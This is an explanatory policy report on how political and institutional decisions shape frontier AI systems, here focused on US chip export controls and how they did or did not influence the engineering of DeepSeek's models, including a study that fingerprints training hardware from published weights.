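# How political and institutional decisions have changed frontier AI systems

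## How a political decision can reach an AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It has learned from very large amounts of text, images and other data to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Private companies build most of these models, but others also make decisions that affect them. Governments license the export of chips and choose which AI products to buy. Judges decide what developers may copy, regulators can order a product off the market, and workers can strike over AI. People disagree about how much such decisions change the models themselves rather than the business around them.

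This report uses eight cases, most of them from 2025 and 2026, to test the disputed claim that social choices have only an indirect effect on how well AI systems behave, by shifting the resources and incentives that engineers respond to. The cases are: US controls on chip exports and the models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek; the June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American company Anthropic; copyright lawsuits over training data; Italy's ban on ChatGPT; the European Union's rule on marking AI-generated text; the terms on which the US government buys AI; China's content rules; and strikes, union campaigns and staff protests. Judging the claim requires knowing how a model is made and where in the process an outsider could intervene.

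### Where a model can change

Political decisions can affect an AI model from the start, through the chips needed to train it. The computing power, data and specialised labour for a leading system now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI. The first training run alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors for weeks or months. Governments can restrict access to these chips with an export control, which requires a government licence before a good or technology goes to foreign countries or persons. Such a rule changes how much computing power a developer has, and of what kind, even if it doesn't mention a model's behaviour. The effect continues after training because finished models also run on chips, and much of the recent gain in capability has come from letting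 models compute for longer when they are used.

Developers also need training data, which they gather from the internet and clean. They remove duplicates, and they can filter out private information, copyrighted works and passages that contain dangerous knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, rates careful data filtering as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from a model after its release. Anyone with a copy of a model can delete a separate filter that runs alongside it, but to undo data filtering they have to teach the model what it never learned.

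In the first training run, called pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Because this run uses so much computing power and data, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as particularly sensitive to policies on either. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not yet been shaped for a particular use.

Post-training determines much of how a model behaves, including what it refuses. Developers train the model further on chosen examples and reward or penalise its outputs, often based on human feedback. They alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. Post-training takes a lot of labour but only moderate computing power, so a developer who has to change a model's answers on some subject will usually try it before repeating pre-training.

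Inference means running the trained model to produce output, and the software around the model affects what users receive. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Many systems include a safety classifier, a separate, smaller model that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it rates as dangerous. A developer can add, tighten or switch off a classifier without changing the main model's weights.

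Usage policy and access involve much less engineering. In a usage policy, the developer sets written or contractual limits on what customers may do with a model. Access covers who gets the model and in what form. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model through a website or a programming interface, while others publish the weights for download. Publication is irreversible, as Casper and colleagues point out, and downloaders can remove most safeguards fairly easily. A government therefore has far more ways to restrict access when the developer has kept the weights.

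These stages don't always happen in order. Developers continue to collect feedback and fine-tune models after release, so a court ruling issued at that point can still lead to changes in a model's weights.

### What counts as an alignment outcome

Researchers commonly describe AI alignment as the problem of ensuring that AI systems behave in line with human intentions or values. *Alignment outcome* here means how far a deployed system behaves as intended, including what it refuses, how honest it is and how well it resists misuse. A deployed system has three layers: the dispositions in the model's weights, the safeguards around the model (mainly classifiers), and the rules on use (usage policy and conditions of access).

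A developer can keep a chatbot from helping a would-be poisoner by teaching the model to refuse during post-training, using a classifier to block its answer, or selling access only to vetted laboratories. All three can deny the poisoner help, but if a thief copies the model's weights, only the trained refusal is copied with them, and retraining may remove even that. This is one reason developers combine safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, a strategy that the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth.

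Some people reserve the word "alignment" for a model's dispositions, and they will object that a classifier controls a model without aligning it. Casper and colleagues draw a similar line, with separate chapters on developing trustworthy systems and on controlling them. The objection is reasonable, but counting only dispositions would exclude by definition a good part of what governments do to AI, and would make it much easier to defend the claim that politics works only indirectly. A broader definition that includes classifiers is preferable because users and victims encounter the whole system. Classifiers and weights still have to be treated separately, because evidence about classifiers is not evidence about weights.

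### The claim that politics works only indirectly

The strongest form of the claim is that governments can move money, chips and data, but only technical work makes a model behave well. On this view, engineers find a model's weights through training, and no minister can dictate them. A parliament could require every chatbot to be honest, but the law would achieve nothing until somebody knew how to train an honest chatbot. Even then, the training method rather than the law would make the chatbot honest. Politics contributes only the conditions under which engineers look for such methods and apply them: budgets, deadlines, fines and time.

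The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* entry defines the tax as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. It credits the researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two ways to deal with that cost. One is to get the tax paid, by persuading individual actors or helping groups coordinate. The other is to reduce the tax, by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or making existing algorithms more alignable. Politics belongs almost entirely to the first approach. The scheme doesn't rule out a law that specifies *how* a developer must pay, but it doesn't single out such laws either.

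Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, treats political will almost as a quantity, with more of it giving researchers more time for safety work. With strong international cooperation, the world gets about ten years of extensive investment in safety. If the US government alone secures a lead, researchers get one to three years. A leading company acting by itself has two to nine months, and where institutions hardly care, a small internal team works with limited computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who wants to delay superintelligence to 2040, similarly said in an interview for Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay would give society "more time to solve the various problems". Although he values politics mainly for the time it provides, his plan would also force more transparency from AI companies and spread power across more companies and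 countries. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a later interview, add that he wants to keep the whole transition reversible.

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) takes the more radical position that politics hardly affects the course of technology. It claims that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses. Its main evidence is simultaneous discovery, such as when Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. The paper also argues that bans succeed only where a good substitute exists, as coal and gas substitute for nuclear power, and that people evade bans on technologies that offer a quick and overwhelming advantage. Britain, for example, outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers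 carried the designs abroad.

Barnett and colleagues have a commercial stake in this conclusion, since their company, Mechanize, exists to automate the economy. Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that people have steered technology before and can do so again by developing some technologies before others. More important for this report, the determinist thesis is narrow. Barnett and colleagues concede that it may be possible to delay a technology or regulate its use. Nobody in this dispute doubts that AI will arrive, and whether a chatbot refuses a request or has a classifier concerns the technology's form and use. One could accept nearly all their claims about AI's arrival and still think that governments decide a good deal about how it behaves.

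The weak point of the indirect claim is the word "only". Any change in a model requires technical work, but it does not follow that everyone else's influence is indirect. Carpenters install the fire doors that a building code requires, but the doors are there because of the code. A defender of the claim can answer that fire doors are a solved problem and honest AI is not. That is a good answer, but it limits the claim to properties that nobody yet knows how to produce. How much of the trouble with AI involves such properties is an empirical question, and Casper and colleagues report that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. In their view, better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability to make developers adopt them. This is evidence against the idea that science is always the bottleneck, but it does not show that the remedy has to be direct,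 since the indirect view already holds that politics supplies incentives.

### The view that society shapes technology

An older literature starts with the technology instead of the political decision. Winner (1980) argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that the design of a device can settle a political issue. His best-known example is a set of overpasses on Long Island, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the curb. According to Winner, the planner Robert Moses had them built low so that twelve-foot buses, and the poor and Black New Yorkers who rode them, could not use his parkways to reach the beach. The story comes from a biography of Moses, and not everyone treats it as established. Allan Dafoe, a social scientist then directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, called it an allegation when he retold it to 80,000 Hours in 2025.

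Winner's argument does not depend on the bridges. He separated "yes or no" choices about whether to adopt a technology from choices about its specific features once it is adopted. Determinists have much less to say about the second kind. He also described how the disability movement of the 1970s drew attention to buses, buildings and sidewalks that shut people out of public life, after which designers began to rebuild them without needing any new science. Winner held that choice is widest when a technology is new, because investment and habit soon fix what people first decided. If that is right for AI, decisions made now could matter for longer than the people making them expect.

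In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) says a research idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. By her account, researchers had most of the algorithms for deep neural networks decades before the networks worked well, because ordinary processors handled the required matrix multiplications badly. That changed when people repurposed graphics chips from video games. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats; a year later, another team solved the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about generative AI, where chips optimised for the Transformer, the dominant design of language models, may lock out designs that would prove better in the long run.

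People often and rightly cite Hooker's history as evidence that society shapes technology, but the effects it describes are indirect. The makers of graphics chips wanted better games and specified nothing about neural networks. Their example shows that even an indirect effect can be enormous.

Some recent papers go further than Winner and treat alignment itself as an institutional problem. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, calls alignment fundamentally a problem of governance rather than engineering alone, and asks whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". *Positive Alignment* (2026) likewise argues that aligning the model alone cannot guarantee beneficial outcomes, and that people should design AI systems together with the incentives and institutions that govern them. *AI Alignment Is Neither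 Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that individually aligned systems can form problematic collectives. These arguments expose a gap in the indirect claim. Saying that only technical work makes a model behave well presupposes that somebody has already decided what "well" means, and engineers have no special authority to decide that. But the arguments are conceptual. They give reasons why political decisions ought to matter to alignment, but don't show that any particular decision has changed a model.

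Dafoe's position falls between the camps. An old saying against determinism holds that technology merely opens the door, and Dafoe adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through", as he told 80,000 Hours. Communities can choose differently for a while. Japan's Tokugawa rulers let the craft of making firearms die out and kept their way of life for about two centuries, until American steamships with heavy guns arrived in 1853. Dafoe also noticed that scholars who study events close up tend to find human choice, while those who study long trends tend to find determinism. He thinks both can be right at their own scale. If so, case studies of single decisions are likely to make politics look powerful, and their results are weak evidence of where AI is heading over fifty years.

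### Direct and indirect effects

Political decisions differ in how precisely they specify a technical change and in which layer the change reaches: dispositions, safeguards or rules on use. An effect is direct when the decision itself specifies the change, such as a required behaviour or component, and indirect when the developer chooses the change in response to new costs, limits or incentives.

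Suppose a parliament wants to stop chatbots from giving betting tips to teenagers. One bill requires every chatbot to run a classifier that blocks betting tips on minors' accounts. If a developer adds the classifier, the effect is direct, because the bill specified that change. A rival bill specifies no component or behaviour, but makes developers repay whatever a minor loses by following a chatbot's tip. One company responds by retraining its model to decline such requests, and another raises its minimum age to 18. Both effects are indirect because the companies chose how to respond, even though retraining changes the model's weights and adding the classifier does not.

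An intermediate case would be a bill that forbids chatbots to give minors betting tips but lets the developer choose how to comply. The new refusal would be a direct effect of the bill, because the bill names it, while the company would decide whether to retrain the model or use a classifier. The bill's influence would still be direct even though engineers implement the change, just as a chief executive directly influences a product by ordering a feature that engineers build.

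Under the broad definition of an alignment outcome, a direct effect on safeguards or rules on use would refute the claim. A defender could then narrow the claim to dispositions, and only a direct effect on the weights would refute that version.

### How to tell whether the decision caused the change

A model may change after a political decision without changing because of it. Four kinds of evidence help, none of them conclusive alone.

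Timing is the easiest to check. A change that came before the decision cannot be its effect, unless the developer saw the decision coming. The plausible delay depends on which stage of development the decision affects. A company can adjust a classifier quickly, but pre-training takes weeks or months, and Hooker estimated that developing a new generation of chip takes two to three years. A redesigned chip that appears a month after a new law was therefore not a response to the law's passage.

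The developer's stated reason is useful evidence, especially when it is embarrassing or damaging to admit, but companies have motives both to exaggerate outside pressure and to deny it. Winner describes a case in which the natural guess, efficiency, would be wrong. In the 1880s, Cyrus McCormick II installed new moulding machines at his Chicago reaper factory, at an estimated cost of $500,000, and used them to break the moulders' union. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years.

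Comparison with developers or places outside the decision's reach provides stronger evidence. If companies under no obligation make the same change at about the same time, the decision probably was not needed. The determinists' examples of simultaneous discovery are persuasive here. But comparing countries can hide a decision's effect, because a company that finds it cheaper to sell one version everywhere will also change its product in countries that did not require the change.

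Finally, the developer may have already planned the change before the decision. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that breakthroughs tend to have a time window. They cannot come before computing is cheap enough, and they are unlikely to come much later, because by then many people can afford to try. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power for a GPT-4-level model became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. Product roadmaps, earlier announcements and half-finished features can also show that a change was already on its way. It is rarely possible to be certain. Hooker admits that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and it is also hard to model what would have happened under a different law. Often the most one can say is that a decision made a change happen sooner, in which case its effect is the time gained, which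 may be months or years, rather than the whole change.

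## US chip export controls and the design of DeepSeek's models

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which it had trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia made the H800 to comply with a US export control, and DeepSeek's engineers later described how they had adapted the model to the chip. Few developers give such detail, so the link between a political decision and a model's design is unusually easy to trace in this case.

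### The controls and the H800

In October 2022 the US government banned the export to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, from 2020, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Nvidia's newer H100 was far more capable than the rule allowed. But the rule considered how fast chips exchange data as well as how fast they calculate, so Nvidia could make a legal version of the H100, called the H800, by slowing the connections. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reports that the H800's NVLink, the connection between chips in the same server, runs at 400 gigabytes per second (GB/s) instead of 900. Nvidia also reduced the chip's speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for language models. According to the chip analysts Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek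 Debates*, the H800 has the same computing power for AI as the H100.

The US government later tightened the rules, and by January 2025 Chinese developers could legally buy only a weaker variant, the H20. The H20 trains models more slowly than the H100 but runs them faster, by about 20% according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that urged the government to block the chip. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20 as well, and Nvidia told investors to expect a $5.5 billion charge, as Fortune (2025) reported.

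DeepSeek had access to chips beyond those it could buy under these rules. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any restriction. Patel and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that the two companies had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, the H100's generation, including some 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. This makes it harder to interpret a remark by Zhao and colleagues that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept their cluster to just over two thousand chips, when the network they designed could connect 16,384. They don't specify whose policy, though the US controls are the obvious candidate. If the estimate of 50,000 is roughly right, the constraint applied much more tightly to this cluster than to the company as a whole.

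### Experts, memory and 8-bit arithmetic

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a dense model, every token passes through all the weights. A mixture of experts divides much of each layer into small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The model computes a score for every expert from the token's current representation, picks the highest scorers, and adds their outputs, weighted by score. A typical layer of DeepSeek-V3 has 256 such experts and uses eight per token, plus one shared expert that processes every token. The model has 671 billion weights, but each token uses only 37 billion. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta.

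Experts chosen too often would overload the chips that hold them while other chips sat idle. To prevent this, DeepSeek adds a small correction to each expert's score. It lowers the correction after any training step in which the expert had too much work and raises it if the expert had too little. The correction affects only which experts are chosen, and the original scores still determine how much each expert's output counts.

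The export controls cannot have inspired the mixture-of-experts design. Google researchers had published GShard, a large mixture of experts, by 2021, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) treats it as the traditional form that DeepSeek refined. The H800 also suits the design worse than the H100, because tokens have to travel between the chips that hold their experts, and data moves more slowly between H800s. In training DeepSeek-V3, traffic between servers took about as long as the computation itself, until DeepSeek found a way to run the two at the same time. The controls may have made the design's savings more valuable, since a company that cannot easily buy chips has more reason to use each one efficiently. But a laboratory with as many H100s as it wanted would save the same number of operations per token and could use them for a larger model.

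Latent attention saves memory rather than computation. While a model writes, it keeps two sets of numbers for every earlier token, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This cache grows with the conversation, and the chip has to read through it for each new token. DeepSeek's method multiplies the token's representation by a learned matrix to get one short vector and stores only that, along with a small piece that records position. Other learned matrices then expand the short vector into keys and values. DeepSeek-V3 stores about 70 kilobytes per token, or 576 two-byte numbers in each of its 61 layers. Llama 3.1 405B stores 516 kilobytes per token, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B stores 327. A conversation of 100,000 tokens would need about 7 gigabytes of cache in DeepSeek-V3 and 52 in the Llama model. The H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory, as *Serving Large Language Models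 on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) notes, so the size of the cache limits how many users can share a chip.

Nvidia slowed the links between H800 chips but didn't reduce their memory, so H100 owners have the same reason to shrink the cache. Meta and Alibaba had already shrunk theirs with a simpler method, in which several parts of the attention mechanism share keys and values. Patel and colleagues reported that DeepSeek's method caught the attention of leading US laboratories. DeepSeek introduced it in May 2024 with DeepSeek-V2, when the H800 already existed, so the dates don't rule out the chip's influence on the design, but nothing in the mechanism depends on the slower links.

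The case that the controls led DeepSeek to train with 8-bit numbers is even weaker. Developers normally store most numbers in 16 bits during training. An 8-bit format called FP8 halves the memory and in theory doubles the speed of multiplication, but it covers a much smaller range, so one unusually large value can make the scale too coarse for the other numbers that share it. DeepSeek therefore used a separate scale for each strip of 128 intermediate results and each 128-by-128 block of weights. The chip's fast multiplication units also keep only about 14 bits of a running total, which produced errors of nearly 2% in a test that added up 4,096 products at a time. To reduce these errors, DeepSeek moved partial sums to slower, more precise units after every 128 products. It also kept attention and the scoring of experts in higher precision. On two smaller models, the training error stayed within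 0.25% of that of a 16-bit run.

DeepSeek-V3 was the first large open model to use FP8 in training, according to Zhao and colleagues. But Nvidia's software had supported FP8 for some time, and Patel and colleagues wrote that leading US laboratories had been training in it too. All Hopper chips sum FP8 products imprecisely, so DeepSeek would have had to solve that problem on an H100 as well. The comparison with unrestricted developers is unusually clear here because they made the same choice earlier.

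### Dividing the work between chips

The slower links most clearly affected how DeepSeek divided calculations among chips. Tensor parallelism splits a single matrix multiplication across several chips, which then have to exchange partial results at every layer. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek avoided it in training because it was inefficient with the H800's limited NVLink bandwidth, though DeepSeek still used it selectively for inference. Training relied instead on pipeline parallelism, in which successive groups of chips each hold a block of layers and pass their results to the next group, and expert parallelism, in which chips hold different experts.

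DeepSeek attributed its avoidance of tensor parallelism to limited bandwidth between chips, which is exactly what Nvidia had cut to comply with the export rule. With more than twice the bandwidth, DeepSeek might well have used some tensor parallelism. However, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* also says that careful memory savings made the method unnecessary, and it calls tensor parallelism costly without mentioning export rules. Tensor parallelism divides a calculation among chips, and leaving it out doesn't change the result apart from rounding. The best-documented change that the controls made to DeepSeek's engineering therefore had almost no effect on the finished weights.

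Node-limited routing restricts which experts a token can use. Zhao and colleagues give the example of 256 experts spread evenly over eight servers, or nodes, with eight chips each, where every token is sent to eight experts. Sending a token to one server over the network takes time *t*, so reaching eight experts on eight different servers would take 8*t*. When several of the experts share a server, the network carries only one copy of the token to it, and NVLink then passes that copy to the right chips inside. The total network time is therefore *Mt*, where *M* is the number of servers the token is sent to.

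If a token's eight experts were chosen at random, each of the eight servers would have about a 34% chance of holding none of them, so the token would visit 8 × (1 − 0.34), or about 5.3, servers on average. DeepSeek caps the number at four. For each server, the model adds the two highest expert scores, keeps the four servers with the highest totals, and selects the token's eight experts from the 128 on those servers. The cap halves traffic compared with the worst case of eight servers, which is the comparison Zhao and colleagues make, but the saving is closer to a quarter compared with random choice. The cap also changes the model itself, because a token sometimes loses an expert it would otherwise have used and the weights adapt to this during training.

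The export control weakened DeepSeek's incentive to adopt its rule of keeping each token on a few servers. The rule exploits the difference between fast links inside a server and slow ones outside, and that difference is smaller for the H800 than for the H100. The H800's 400 GB/s is the total for both directions, which leaves 200 each way, of which DeepSeek could use about 160. The network card for each chip delivers about 40 GB/s in practice, so the ratio is four to one. An H100 with the same network card and the same proportional losses would have about 360 GB/s inside the server, a ratio of nine to one.

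DeepSeek calculates that, with NVLink connections of 160 GB/s inside each server and nominal 50 GB/s links between servers, a token can use an average of 3.2 experts per server before NVLink becomes the bottleneck. Four servers could thus supply up to 13 experts with the same communication overhead, though the model uses eight. On the H100, the figure would be about seven per server, so two servers could supply all eight. An H100 owner could therefore have limited each token to fewer servers than DeepSeek did, if the narrower choice of experts did not harm the model. DeepSeek-V2 had already limited the number of devices a token could visit.

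LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes one practical test of the design on chips with full NVLink bandwidth. A team rebuilt DeepSeek's inference system on 96 H100s and nearly matched the performance that DeepSeek had reported. The design evidently works on the H100, the chip it was supposedly built to do without, but the result doesn't show that it is the best design for that chip. The test also covered only inference, where DeepSeek sends the traffic between experts through the network cards and hardly needs NVLink for it.

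### Efficiency, shortage and distillation

People who think the controls backfired argue that the chip shortage taught Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently. Some evidence supports this. Zhao and colleagues describe several features of DeepSeek-V3 as ways to work around the H800's limits, and Fortune found in 2025 that Chinese companies had trained competitive models even on the H20, which Nvidia had made much slower for training. A shortage can also influence which ideas a company spends months developing, even if none of those ideas required a shortage.

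DeepSeek's efficiency is hard to attribute to the export controls because other developers were becoming more efficient too. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of four each year. DeepSeek-V3 appeared seven months after GPT-4o, the OpenAI model to which it was often compared. At that rate, a developer in any country should have been able to match GPT-4o with less than half the computing power by then. Google, which had plenty of chips, released a reasoning model that was cheaper to use than DeepSeek's R1 a month before R1 appeared. The widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million for V3 covers only the chip time for the final version, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip. It leaves out earlier experiments, and Patel and colleagues believe that DeepSeek's total spending on hardware was well over $500 million.

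Supporters of the controls point to signs that a lack of chips has held Chinese companies back. In June 2024, Fortune relayed a report that Chinese companies were rationing their AI services because they were short of chips. One of them, the video platform Kuaishou, limited how many people could try its video generator, Kling. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million Nvidia H200s to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. DeepSeek estimates in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its latest model trails the best ones in reasoning by three to six months. It is hard to say how much of that gap comes from chips and how much from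 data, money or experience.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to. A shortage of chips can lead a company to get more out of each one and still leave it with a worse model than it would have built with more chips. Judging whether the controls "worked" therefore requires deciding whether efficiency or total capability matters more. Both effects encourage designs that are cheaper to train and run, which unrestricted companies were also pursuing.

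Distillation is a rival explanation for how DeepSeek got such good results from so few chips. It means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so the second developer benefits from the first's computing. Patel and colleagues thought that part of DeepSeek's training data came from OpenAI's models, in breach of OpenAI's terms of service. DeepSeek says openly that it used a version of the technique internally when it trained DeepSeek-V3 to reason using R1. Distillation could explain some of the model's skill, but not its cache of 70 kilobytes per token or its cap of four servers, because training data doesn't determine a model's architecture. It therefore weakens the case that clever engineering under pressure explains DeepSeek's performance, but has no bearing on whether export controls shaped the models' design.

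A model trained on the answers of another company's model, a method called distillation, may pick up habits along with skills, perhaps including the way it declines requests. If a shortage of chips made distillation more attractive to DeepSeek, the export controls could have influenced its models' behaviour. This is speculation, and it is doubtful that shortage was the motive, since copying would also be cheap for a company with abundant chips.

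### Blackwell fingerprints in published weights

All of this assumes that Chinese developers were short of the best chips. In December 2025, Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed a claim from unnamed sources that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwells, the generation after Hopper. The sources said people had installed the chips in data centres abroad, dismantled the equipment after inspections, and shipped it to China.

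Technical evidence followed on 12 November 2026, when Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. The method relies on the random numbers that a developer fills a model with at the start of training. A program generates them from a starting number called a seed, and the chip produces them in many parallel threads. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, explains that the entire finding depends on working out the number of threads. Chips with different numbers of processor cores arrange the same random sequence differently. Traces of the starting values survive in the finished weights, so a researcher with enough computing power can search for the seed and arrangement that reproduce them. Nvidia's B200 and B300 have 148 cores, and the GB200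 and GB300 have 152.

Six models that four Chinese companies had released since April 2026 matched Blackwell chips. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3 matched the 148-core type. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash matched the 152-core type. K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be the same model with more post-training, so there may be only five independent cases. Earlier models from all four companies matched Hopper chips. The newest readable models from five other Chinese developers, including Alibaba and Tencent, also matched Hopper, which makes it less likely that the method matches any recent model to Blackwell.

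Unemployment Labs tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time. The search covered about six trillion combinations, so chance alone could produce a match of about 8 sigma (sigma measures how far a result stands out from random variation). The strongest evidence for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, the researchers also reproduced the match on Blackwell chips.

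The statistical match is very strong, but it identifies only the chip that generated the starting values. A developer could generate those values on one machine and train the model on another. This would be odd at scale, and the known cases suggest that developers rarely do it, but the weights alone cannot rule it out. Specially configured AMD chips could leave the same pattern, though Unemployment Labs ruled them out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and thinks them very unlikely for the other models. AMD's chips are also restricted, so using them would do little for the companies' defence. The fingerprint does not show where the chip was, so a Chinese company might have used Blackwells in a data centre abroad, and Unemployment Labs does not claim that anyone broke the law. The method also cannot distinguish an H800 from an H100, so the claim that DeepSeek-V3 was trained on H800s still relies on DeepSeek's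 own account.

*DeepSeek-V4* reports that the company removed the cap on how many servers a token can visit. The cap made sense when fast links connected only the eight chips within a server. A GB200 rack joins 72 chips at 900 GB/s each way, so a token can reach many more chips before it needs a slow connection. By DeepSeek's formula for the new model, each GB/s of bandwidth lets a chip performing about 6.1 trillion operations per second hide its communication behind computation. The rack's links are therefore enough for about 5,500 trillion operations per second, and a 50 GB/s network card for only about 300 trillion. DeepSeek's H800s sustained 432 trillion while training DeepSeek-V3, more than such a card could support by this formula. The calculation ignores the bandwidth saved by sending one copy of a token per server, but it suggests why a developer might want the cap on the old machines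 and not the new ones.

DeepSeek attributes the change to a redesign of how it distributes the work and does not mention Blackwell. V4-Flash also dropped the cap, even though its fingerprint points to the B200 or B300, which Nvidia usually sells in eight-chip servers. Better software may therefore explain more of the change than new hardware does. The server cap, which looked like an adaptation to scarce hardware, lasted only one generation of models.

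DeepSeek's drive for efficiency outlasted the cap. With a context of one million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per new token and 10% of the cache that DeepSeek-V3.2 would need. If DeepSeek built V4-Pro on Blackwells, which are among the best chips available, and still worked this hard to save memory, then the H800's slow links were not the main reason for its interest in saving memory. But Blackwells obtained indirectly are probably scarce and expensive, so the controls may still add to the pressure to be efficient.

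### DeepSeek on Huawei's chips

The controls have affected which hardware DeepSeek's models can use, and Huawei's Ascend processors are China's main domestic alternative to US chips. Chow and Chen reported in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that when DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Huawei announced that its newest chips, the Ascend 950PR and 950DT, could run it from the first day. According to The Information, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had already ordered hundreds of thousands of these chips. DeepSeek had also tested the software that moves tokens between the model's experts. It ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a strong conventional version on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware. Nvidia's own inference software, however, did not work well with V4 at first, and analysts at SemiAnalysis had to repair part of the code.

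It is less clear whether DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei's chips. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had, but the fingerprints point to Nvidia. Both accounts could be true if "training" refers to different stages. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) had examined this ambiguity three months before the fingerprint study. In a leaked talk with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly put the company's allocation at about 16,000 Huawei Ascend chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Cunningham found the comparison reasonable for inference, where memory speed matters most. For training a frontier model, he estimated that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight to ten Ascends. He concluded that DeepSeek's Ascends could plausibly handle its inference and much of its post-training, which consists largely of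 the model producing answers to be scored. He saw no proof that they had handled V4's pre-training.

Most of what the different sources report would be explained if DeepSeek used Blackwell chips for pre-training and Huawei's chips for later stages and for serving customers. This division of labour also shows the limits of the domestic supply. DeepSeek warned at V4's release that its capacity to serve traffic would be limited until Huawei shipped large Ascend systems in quantity in the second half of the year.

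Huawei's hardware imposes some technical choices. The older Ascend 910C has no native support for FP8, so DeepSeek has converted its models to 8-bit whole numbers to run them on it. The 950 series supports FP8 directly. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, even trained a model, LongCat-2.0, on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Unemployment Labs found no trace of Nvidia hardware in the published weights, which supports Meituan's account. Cunningham says LongCat's architecture was apparently built around the limits of those chips. The model examines only part of a long text at each step, predicts several tokens at once, and uses a block of 135 billion weights to look up common patterns instead of calculating them.

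The controls are more likely to have shaped LongCat than DeepSeek-V3, because LongCat's developer, Meituan, had to use chips far weaker than the H800. However, the weaker chips explain some of LongCat's features better than others. DeepSeek also uses sparse attention and multi-token prediction, but on Nvidia hardware, so the chips may not explain why LongCat uses them. The lookup block uses more memory to reduce computation, which is a strange way to adapt to chips whose main weakness, by Meituan's own account, was too little memory. The six-way division of work across the cluster fits the hardware explanation best, but it again concerns how the model is trained more than the model that results.

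### Effects on behaviour

The export controls restrict chips. Unlike the June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, they don't name any model or set requirements for how a model should behave. They influenced DeepSeek's models indirectly, because Nvidia's engineers chose to slow the links between its chips and DeepSeek's engineers then chose how to respond. This is true even of DeepSeek's use of tensor parallelism, the design choice most closely connected to the rule.

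The figures for DeepSeek-V3 make it implausible that the shortage left DeepSeek with too little computing power to make its models safe. Post-training took 5,000 of the model's 2,788,000 chip-hours, or less than 0.2%, which would be about two and a half hours on the full cluster. Doing ten times as much would have added less than 2% to the total. However, the post-training figure excludes experiments and the computing that produced the training examples, and later models need much more. For V4, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in mathematics, coding and other areas, then merged their abilities into one model. A shortage could restrict that kind of work, but DeepSeek would still decide how much of it to devote to refusals or honesty.

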